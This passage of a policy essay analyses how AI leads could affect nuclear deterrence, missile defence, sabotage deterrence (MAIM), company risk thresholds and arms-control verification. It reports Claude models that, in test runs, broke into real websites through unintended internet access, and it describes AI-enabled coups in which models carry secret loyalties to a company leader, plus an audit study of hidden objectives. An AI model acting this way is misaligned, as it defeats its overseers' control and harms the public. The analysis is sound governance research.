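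For a disarming strike, though, uncertainty about effects matters at least as much as the labour. An attacker can't test its software on the real command network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. It would have to practise on a model of the network, which would be inaccurate because the network is secret. Staying inside the network for months also gives the defender time to notice the intrusion. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automated attackers are fast but conspicuous, so they may do worse than people against a specific, well-guarded target.

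Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. A cyberattack would therefore be more useful for delaying retaliation than for disarming a country. An hour's delay might give the attacker enough time to destroy launchers and submarines, but only if it had already found them.

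### The cost of missile defence

Interceptors have to find and hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch. The attacker can surround each warhead with decoys that look the same to radar. AI could help tell them apart, but it would have to learn from the rival's missile tests, which the rival could make misleading. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

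Pimpale's main argument is that AI could change the economics of missile defence. Defence is hopeless if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but affordable if the interceptor costs only $100,000. Getting from $10 million to $100,000 would require a hundredfold fall in cost. Pimpale forecasts only a roughly tenfold fall for military hardware, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

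The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale examined suggest that even a tenfold fall in cost would be difficult. Research and administration, the parts that AI could most easily take over, make up about half of one company's spending and nearly 70% of the other's. If both cost nothing, rockets would be two to three times cheaper. For a tenfold saving, materials, components and factory work would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks components could become much cheaper, because a device that helps a satellite keep its orientation can cost $100,000 but contain parts worth only a few thousand.

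Robot factories could supply the rest of the saving. They would also give the leader more to spend, and a richer country can defend itself even when defence costs more than attack. If the leader must spend $10 on defence for each $1 the rival spends on missiles, it needs more than ten times the rival's budget. If output doubles every year, a nine-month head start gives the leader only about 1.7 times the output of an otherwise equal rival. That would be far too little at today's costs, but it could be enough if interceptors became as cheap as missiles and the rival used no decoys.

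Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of kilometres, and a desperate state could smuggle weapons into the leader's ports.

### How long a rival would have to adapt

Whether these countermeasures arrive in time depends on whether the rival can adapt as fast as the leader's advantage grows. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think rivals will usually adapt in time, but that the most likely cause of a dangerous gap is a very fast rise in AI ability. Such a gap could also open with slower AI progress if the rival's government failed to react.

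A rival would probably notice thousands of new satellites or ocean sensors and begin to respond before they were ready, but it might not notice software that finds missile launchers in images the leader already has. An advance in intelligence analysis could therefore be more dangerous than a more impressive weapon that takes years to build, and it would not require self-improving AI or new factories.

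The leader would still have to trust a program that it could not test without going to war. A president would also be reluctant to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked. Pimpale expects this reluctance to weaken as missiles become more accurate, because accurate missiles can carry smaller warheads that cause little fallout. A strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But greater accuracy would not make the intelligence behind a first strike more certain.

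### What a lead is worth if retaliation survives

Economic superiority alone has not given states much control over nuclear-armed opponents. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the output of North Korea. Neither advantage has let the richer side dictate to the other government on the matters it cares about most. Nuclear theorists argue that this is because the side willing to run the greater risk prevails in such disputes, and a regime fighting for its survival will run almost any risk.

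A leader could still take markets, influence and resources in space, because a nuclear threat is much less believable over these than over a country's territory or government. If the leader advanced in small steps, its rival might never reach a point where nuclear war looked better than giving way. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons. If a leader could intimidate their protectors, or make these countries a better offer, it might control most of the world while Russia and China stayed independent.

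That would fall short of the complete domination in Bostrom's definition, but the difference might not matter to the people living under it. Domination could also become complete later, because a leader whose economy kept growing faster than its rivals' could eventually afford sensors and interceptors that are far too expensive now. A surviving second-strike capability therefore protects a rival only as long as the rival can afford to maintain it.

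### Why a rival might attack first

A government that foresaw this outcome might prefer to fight while it still could. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines this danger. Its main finding, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, is that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive weapons, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Leaders could therefore start a war because of expectations that are wrong.

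Suppose that domination by a rival would be half as bad as nuclear war, and that attacking the rival has a 50% chance of preventing domination and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. Attacking then makes sense only if the government thinks domination is at least 40% likely without an attack. If the risk of nuclear war were 30%, attacking would not make sense even if domination were certain. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a government would be tempted to try quiet sabotage long before missile strikes, because sabotage is less likely to escalate. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, whereas losing an AI race is much harder to picture.

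### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this temptation to create stability, through an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to sabotage any AI project that looked like a bid for dominance, so no state would start one. The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on other targets.

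The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the attack would come before the other side had done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare such an attack to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their clearest red line, which would trigger sabotage, is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement.

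Critics doubt that anyone could tell when a rival had crossed that line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that AI research becomes automated gradually and that no single event resembles a missile launch. They also think the threat might not be credible. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could risk nuclear war by attacking an American data centre.

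Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have never defined exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out. This is a good reply to the demand for precision, but it doesn't address visibility. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company could hand over its research to AI without any outward sign. Hendrycks and Khoja expect inspections to help, and argue that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, calls this argument circular, because a state would already need to see a rival's research before it could use the threat of sabotage to get inspections.

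MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage only delays a rival's project. Developers keep saved copies of a model and can go back to one if someone tampers with its training. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on. A state that wanted to stop its rival would have to threaten wider attacks, which would bring back the danger of war.

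How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the sabotage. Delaying superhuman AI would not prevent it from ever existing, but it may be enough to preserve a balance of power. For example, if weapons research ran ten times as fast as before, sabotage that cut a leader's head start from nine months to three would reduce its technological lead from almost seven years to just over two.

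In the longer term, the problem is that developers will improve their defences. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that secretly hardened projects would be destabilising and want states to deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable. A government that believed its survival depended on those data centres would find that hard to accept.

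### Dispersed factories and secret weapons research

MAIM is designed mainly to deter recursive self-improvement. A state that used competent AI to design weapons, but never let AI redesign itself, would not cross MAIM's clearest red line. Rivals could announce another red line, such as automated work on finding submarines, but it would be much harder to observe whether a state had crossed it.

The threat also depends on large, fragile targets. A leading AI project needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Weapons research could use far less computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers, a single leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of them. Running 100,000 automated weapons scientists would therefore take only a small part of that capacity, and a government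 could fit the computers into an existing classified laboratory. It would still need a large data centre to train the model, but afterwards it could store copies in many places. Destroying the data centre would then reduce the government's computing power but not eliminate the model, which is why Pimpale thinks sabotage has to come early.

Factories are easier to see but harder to threaten. Once automated industry had spread across thousands of sites, stopping it would mean bombing a whole economy. In the first few years there would be fewer targets. Denain and Rivière estimated that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large plants. These would all depend on a small supply of precision gears, and China could slow an American build-up without sabotage by refusing to export such parts. But a factory that makes warehouse robots is an ordinary business, so a government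 that attacked one would struggle to convince anyone that it had acted in self-defence.

Secrecy has limits too. The research that is easiest to hide, in cryptography and cyber operations, is unlikely to disarm a nuclear power by itself. Interceptors in orbit and satellites that search for submarines would do more, but the leader would have to launch and test them where others could watch. The main exception is again software that finds hidden weapons in existing data. Sabotage offers little protection against such software, and states would have trouble covering it in agreements.

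A rival could protect itself without knowing what the leader was doing, by building more launchers, decoys and submarines or keeping more of them on the move. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States take a similar approach and build up its resilience and its ability to counter AI-enabled forces, whether or not it wins the race.

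Some of these precautions would make accidental nuclear war more likely. Trucks that drive faster crash more often, and a government that feared for its command network might let junior officers fire without orders or remove steps from the launch procedure. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear-armed states to use AI more dangerously the less they trust their second strike, for instance by letting a crisis escalate at machine speed. A leader could therefore make itself less safe by threatening a rival's nuclear forces, even if it never meant to attack them.

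## Monitoring AI research inside companies

A foreign government would struggle to detect automated weapons research, but the company that developed the AI model might notice it. The company knows how much computing power each project and customer uses, and it can often read their requests. Developers are therefore likely to have the earliest evidence of a dangerous spillover into weapons or robotics, if they look for it and the work runs on their own computers.

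### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for further safeguards. A model reaches the "Automated R&D in key domains" threshold by fully automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The policy's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. The threshold's wording dates from version 3.0 of February 2026 and remains in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

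The measurable part of the threshold covers only AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost, or if AI progress as a whole doubles in speed, probably because of automation. The pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

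In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is met only if the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. It would not be met if AI made research much faster but new ideas became harder to find at the same rate, keeping overall progress level. Anthropic says it wants to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and has found this hard to define.

That aim is sensible but leaves out much of the danger that remains without recursive self-improvement. Very large numbers of copies of an AI that stayed at one level of capability could still design missiles. Such an AI would never meet the second test, and it would meet the first only if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

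Even for AI research, it is hard to tell whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's October estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic is about where the second test begins, but the estimate's range extends well above and below that point.

### AI research as a proxy for other fields

Anthropic gives three reasons for testing only AI research: the work suits current models, it is easier to assess than other fields, and faster AI progress would bring all the other dangers sooner.

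Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) stated that the value at stake in automated research could be a multiple of that in any other category it examined. It judged the risk from Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, by using AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields of research. Its section on automated research contains no tests of robotics, energy or weapons engineering.

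The tests of how well models do AI research had nearly stopped being useful. On one set, a score below 0.6 would have shown that Opus 4.6 fell short of an entry-level researcher, and it scored 0.613. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe "very low".

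In May, METR published an outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, the lowest possible answer was a chance below 50%, so the result would have been just as reassuring if all 16 had thought the chance was 40%. Five at first gave a higher answer. After Anthropic contacted them, four chose the lowest option and the fifth never answered the question directly.

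METR thought the proxy was probably sound but noted that Anthropic had never argued for it. Anthropic could have compared AI with human experts in several fields, or run trials to measure how much AI helps them. METR also pointed out that AI might speed up research dramatically even if people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation was not enough.

METR accepted the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. The absence of public reports is good evidence about ordinary users but weak evidence about a secret weapons programme. The review was also less independent than an audit because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic didn't remove anything.

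In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic also considered robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors and weapons development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. One person the company interviewed estimated that AI had made robotics research about 10% faster. In biotechnology, physical work was still limiting the gains, and in most other fields it was too early to see much. This broader review narrows the gap that METR identified, but a single interview can't establish how fast a whole field is moving.

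Anthropic's new test of AI research asks models to diagnose problems that its staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Webull reported that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", up from "very low" in February, and did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of its research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Anthropic also rated the risk as low for a later model, Mythos 5.1.

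### When the proxy would fail

The proxy gives early warning only if AI research is automated before the other fields. That is plausible for robotics and most weapons, where physical tests take time, but less plausible for cryptography. Mythos Preview found the weakness in the HAWK signature scheme although it was far below the 85% mark for AI research. This single discovery does not mean cryptography has been automated, but it occurred in a field that matters to national security while the proxy still indicated low risk.

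A model could also be mediocre at AI research and excellent at engineering. In Anthropic's September tests of intelligence and weapons work, the models' ranking changed from one task to another, so no single score could have predicted all the results. Mythos Preview's typical error in working out where a photograph was taken was 37 km, compared with 181 km for Claude Opus 5. But Opus 5 was better at writing software that drops a payload from a simulated drone onto a weaving target in gusty wind. Its payload landed within five metres of the target on 28% of flights, compared with 4% for Mythos Preview. Performance could vary even more across tasks for a model trained specially on a missile maker's records, and such a model might never go through a leading developer's tests.

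Capability tests also don't account for how many copies of a model are run. A model that scores below every threshold could still speed up a weapons programme if a defence ministry ran 100,000 copies of it.

Direct tests like those in September are the obvious remedy. Anthropic says that AI could also improve sensing in space and undersea warfare, and that tests that provide early warning in these areas will be crucial. Such tests would be much more informative about the threat to missile submarines than any measure of AI research.

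### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also have thresholds for AI research. The table uses these versions.

| Developer | Threshold for automated AI research | Robotics or conventional weapons research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles and seems set to accelerate further | Named in the policy, but not part of the measurable test |
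| OpenAI | "High": every researcher in effect gains a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": AI outperforms human research scientists, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could fully automate any team working on AI at a comparable cost | No threshold |

OpenAI's lower threshold should apply well before Anthropic's, since it requires only a very good assistant. Its upper threshold isn't met until progress is five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's is met when progress is twice as fast. Both companies also track biological, chemical and cyber risks, so they would catch some dangerous spillovers in those areas.

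The omission of robotics is most notable at Google DeepMind, which builds leading robot models. If its language models began to speed up its robot research, the company would see this firsthand, but that version of the framework would not require it to respond.

### Measuring spillover directly

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, proposes that companies track how AI is changing their research as well as what it can do in tests. One indicator is the share of research spending that goes to computing and equipment, which should rise as AI takes over work from people. Others include how researchers divide their time and how often AI systems try to get around human oversight. Companies could easily publish some of these figures.

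The same approach would work for weapons and robotics with different indicators.

| Indicator | What would suggest a spillover | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in each field | A steep rise in work on weapons or robot design | Civilian engineering can look much the same |
| Specialised models | A developer trains a version on a weapons or robot maker's records | The maker could adapt an open-weight model by itself |
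| Large customers' projects | One customer runs thousands of copies on a design for months | It could spread the work over many accounts, much as the missile group in Yemen split its work across sessions |
| Time from design to working prototype | Each new prototype takes less time than the last | More money or a simpler design has the same effect |

Monitors have to measure computing in absolute amounts, because a large weapons effort might use only a tiny share of a company's total. According to figures from Chan, Winter and colleagues, 100,000 automated researchers would use about 50 billion tokens a day, or 0.5% of what OpenAI's computers can generate. A report that gave only percentages might round this to zero.

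The time from design to prototype is the most direct measure, because it includes the physical work that limits most weapons programmes. If a missile maker used to need 24 months for each prototype and now needs eight, development has become three times as fast, regardless of the AI model's test scores. However, this evidence comes late, and the weapons maker and the government that buys from it have it, but the AI company usually doesn't. A defence ministry that compared its suppliers' prototype times with their use of AI could notice a speed-up that none of the AI companies could see.

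Reports also have to come often enough. Anthropic issues its risk reports every three to six months, and each can leave out the last 30 days before publication. A change just after one report's cut-off date could therefore go unreported for about seven months. If weapons research were running ten times as fast as before, those seven months would contain almost six years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. But the company has to notice the added risk first, and the tests it would use are for AI research and misbehaving models.

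Companies do not always notice problems in their own systems quickly. Mowshowitz describes 141,006 test runs in which Claude models had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, including three in which they broke into real websites. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The August report also disclosed an eleven-month lapse, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both problems involved risks that Anthropic was actively trying to control. A spillover into robotics, which it had only begun to examine, could easily go unnoticed for longer.

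### What state laws cover

American states have begun to turn such company policies into law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. As a result, the laws have some of the same gaps.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against staff who report grave dangers. They must also assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

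But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and it must do so in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a company's models made one country's drones or factories far better than everyone else's, that would not count as such an incident. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. When Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its classified network, California cannot see what the weapons designers ask, and OpenAI most likely can't either.

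New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting incidents. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Audits should make companies' reports more reliable, but if an auditor checks a company against its own framework, and that framework tests only AI research, the audit is unlikely to reveal a spillover into missile development.

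A federal law might not close the gap either. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes one that would cover automated research only where it could worsen biological, cyber or loss-of-control risks. The law would mostly exclude robotics, energy and conventional weapons, which Anthropic's own policy names or implies. In other respects, the proposal is stronger than the company's current practice. Independent evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, test the most capable models and publish their disagreements.

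### When the company or a faction is the danger

All these arrangements depend on people wanting to report the spillovers they see. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider the opposite case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), where they argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys no one else. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its AI, so that military robots pass every inspection and later follow that person's orders. Or a few insiders could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, planning, persuasion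 and hacking until they were strong enough to seize power.

A faction trying to seize one government would need a much smaller advantage than a state trying to dominate its rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The conspirators would not have to find submarines or stop missiles, and if they took over a nuclear power they would inherit its arsenal. They also would not need an industrial explosion, because they could take control of robots the state had already bought. A company with little chance of outgrowing the world economy might therefore still be able to seize a government.

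Exclusive access to a model does not yet seem to give a company a decisive advantage. Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily and outsiders cannot use it, but Mowshowitz calculates that it is only about a month ahead of the company's other models on a broad index of ability. That index may understate the model's value for research, where its lead was larger. The danger would grow if companies kept their best models private for longer while research sped up.

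In its policy, Anthropic recommends that, once research is automated, the whole industry restrict and monitor insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", so that none of them can misuse the models. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these industry-wide recommendations alone, but it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems.

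How well monitoring works depends heavily on who receives the results. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy give final approval to each risk report before it goes to the board and a body of outside trustees. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted version, which would make a secret project harder to hide. The trustees can also order an outside review, but had not done so for the August report. Such a review is compulsory only when a model has crossed the threshold for AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, and by then a faction might already have what it needs.

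Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers forbid misuse by anyone, including their own leaders, and check their models for secret loyalties. There is some evidence that such checks can work. In a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data. A government that buys AI for its army should therefore insist on more access than an ordinary customer gets. The hidden aim in the experiment was fairly simple, though, and a determined company could hide a loyalty much more carefully.

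They also want developers to share their best systems with several independent groups, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Sharing makes it harder for one faction to gain an ability that nobody else has, but each additional user increases the risk of theft or misuse. Giving a legislature's experts and a few outside auditors supervised access would avoid much of this risk, because they would not need copies of the model.

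### Secrecy, privacy and legitimate defence work

Closer monitoring would mostly flag innocent projects. Suppose a developer hosts 10,000 large engineering projects, ten of which are hidden weapons programmes. If its monitoring software detects 90% of the weapons programmes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones. Someone would then have to read confidential designs from about 100 innocent companies. Anthropic has introduced filters to block weapons development, but expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses.

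Developers would intrude less if they first monitored how much each customer uses their models. A customer that uses a billion tokens a day is running the equivalent of about 2,000 researchers, and few customers need that many. A developer could ask those customers to state the purpose of their work and rely on its ordinary filters for the rest. This check would miss small groups, but they are also the least likely to have the test sites and factories that a decisive weapon requires.

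Democracies also have good reasons to use AI in their own defence. Some of the work that would raise these indicators, such as better decoys or safer command networks, might make a disarming strike less likely. Blocking all such work would mean that only governments with their own models could do it. The purpose of monitoring lawful military work should therefore be to ensure that someone outside the programme knows how fast it is moving.

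Publishing that information could be dangerous. If the United States announced that AI had tripled the speed of its submarine-detection research, a rival might conclude that it had to act soon. Confidential reports to a government agency would avoid this, but they would be of little use if the people running the agency planned to misuse the research themselves. Sending the reports to a legislative committee that includes the opposition would make them harder to suppress, but would also make a leak more likely. That risk seems worth taking for research that could change who governs the country, but perhaps not for every drone contract.

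## Monitoring arms programmes and factories between states

A government that reported its weapons research only to its own legislature would do little to reassure its rivals. They would want verification, meaning their own ways to check that others keep an agreement. A state can do part of this alone, with satellites and spies, but the rest requires the other side to admit inspectors or instruments.

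*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a University of Oxford report, rates how well states could check several kinds of agreement. It concludes that states cannot yet check rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For agreements on AI-enabled weapons, it rates the prospects "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years. This is a problem because a lead that did not depend on recursive self-improvement would come mainly from weapons and factories.

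### What states can observe

The warning times in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

| What states could monitor | Visible from outside | Needs inspectors | Easy to hide | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Buildings, power lines, waste heat | What the chips compute | Small clusters, or weapons work at a known site | A year or more for a new site, none for a change of use |
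| Weapons tests | Missile launches, nuclear explosions, new satellites | Test results and indoor experiments | Simulations, cyber tools, small drone flights | Years for missile defence, months for drones, perhaps none for software |
| Factories and key parts | New buildings, deliveries, trade in parts | What the factory makes, and how many | Conversions inside existing buildings, stockpiles, workshops | Several months |
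| Deployed forces | Silos, bombers, submarines in port | Weapons in storage and their software | Drones in containers, mobile launchers | Days, or none |

Weapons tests give the best evidence from a distance. Seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than a kiloton, and infrared satellites can detect large missile launches. A leading state that wanted to intercept hundreds of warheads would need many test launches, which would give rivals time to add decoys. But software that finds missile launchers in stored satellite images needs no visible test.

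Small weapons already in the field are the hardest to monitor. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia and hidden in trucks. One of the bases was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Russia's own security services did not find the drones in time, so foreign inspectors would have little hope of counting such weapons.

Inspecting the weapons themselves could reveal details of their design, and Harack and colleagues point out that almost any such detail could help an enemy counter the weapon. The owner can also load different software after the inspectors leave, so a limit on the number of drones would be easier to check than a rule about how they behave.

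### Checking what a data centre computes

Harack and colleagues propose a way for a state to inspect the work done in a data centre without learning its owner's secrets. Devices on the data centre's network compute short codes from all the traffic. The codes reveal nothing about the data, but the owner can't produce different data that matches them. The inspecting state picks some codes at random, and the owner sends the data behind them to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together. Software there confirms that the data matches the codes, tests whether the work broke the rules and releases only the result.

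Checking a random sample of requests costs less than checking all of them. If one request in 10,000 broke the rules, checking 30,000 requests would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the software can recognise forbidden work, which is difficult when engineers do similar calculations for a missile and a civilian rocket.

Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install the network devices within months, but new monitoring features inside AI chips would take years to spread. A later article, *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), presents such tools as a way to make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

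*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six "layers" of verification. Each would have to confirm both what the declared computers did and that nobody had hidden others. The first layer uses security features inside the chips. The second intercepts the data that chips exchange. The third measures things such as power use to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

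To stay hidden, a violator would have to defeat every layer. If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 98% of the time. However, a small and loyal team might defeat all three of the layers that rely on people, which would reduce the figure to 88%. Even that is too optimistic for now, because Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner.

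### Weapons research with existing models

Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. That covers training a leading AI model. A weapons laboratory could instead run a model it already had or had downloaded, so a limit on training would not affect it.

Binder assumes one server for about 130 people. At that ratio, 10,000 automated weapons researchers would need about 77 servers, or roughly 600 chips if each server holds eight. That is well below the scheme's range. A workforce of 100,000 would need about 6,000 chips and might fall within it.

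Hidden chips are also more dangerous when a state needs only many competent researchers, rather than an intelligence explosion. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. But a state could use those chips immediately to run competent researchers. On Chan and colleagues' rough estimate, OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of 20 million researchers, and 1.5% of that would be 300,000. Most weapons would still need physical tests, which rivals might see.

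*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would restrict dangerous AI research and large training runs but preserve access to current AI applications. Because the agreement aims to prevent superintelligence, a weapons laboratory could presumably keep using today's models.

States could instead make rules about running models. Harack and colleagues suggest forbidding certain subjects, limiting how much computing power one user may use, or reserving sensitive uses for approved people. Armies would have to accept these rules on their own computers. They might agree if inspectors checked the records only after a delay, when the secrets mattered less. But if research ran at ten times its old speed, a one-year delay would let a laboratory make ten years of progress before anyone checked.

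### What naval limits and nuclear safeguards achieved

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The countries appointed no inspectors, but each navy could count the others' battleships fairly well because the ships were few and enormous and took years to build. The United States had the industry to outbuild everyone, yet it accepted equality with Britain to end an expensive race. This is an encouraging precedent for asking a leading state to give up part of its advantage.

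The competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them until a second treaty added limits in 1930. Japan then built cruisers with the smaller guns that the new rules favoured, but designed them to take larger guns, which it fitted after the treaties lapsed. It also built the largest battleships in history so secretly that American intelligence badly underestimated their size.

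Other states can find and count data centres and missile silos, as they could battleships. Drones are more like the cruisers, and states would probably build more of them under a treaty that limited only large weapons. Robot factories raise the same problem as the guns, because a lawful factory could later make something else.

Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect a state diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The more quickly a state could turn a material into a bomb, the sooner the agency aims to detect a loss. Its goal is to do so within about one month for separated plutonium and one year for low-enriched uranium.

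Baker and colleagues used the IAEA's framework as the starting point for their own. The IAEA's approach suits factories less well, because robots need no material as rare and easy to measure as plutonium. Even with plutonium and uranium, inspectors can miss what a state doesn't declare. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the agency inspected the material Iraq had declared. The agency later obtained wider rights of access in countries that agreed to them.

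Detecting a weapons programme also doesn't guarantee that other states will stop it. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years of warning and failed to prevent the test.

### How often inspectors would have to visit a car plant

A factory would give much less warning. Denain and Rivière estimate that a company could convert a car plant to make robots in as little as six to ten months. Suppose that two states agree to limit robot production, and that one of them starts a conversion the day after inspectors leave. The inspectors discover it on their next visit, and their government takes another month to confirm the evidence and decide what to do. The time left is then

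time left = conversion time − interval between visits − decision time

| Interval between visits | Time left if conversion takes 6 months | Time left if it takes 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 8 months |
| 2 months | 3 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |

Twice-yearly visits would therefore be useless against a fast conversion. The table is also slightly optimistic, because the early work might look like preparation for a new car model. If inspectors couldn't tell the difference for the first two months, even monthly visits would leave only two months at the faster plant. Permanent cameras would help, but someone would still have to interpret the pictures.

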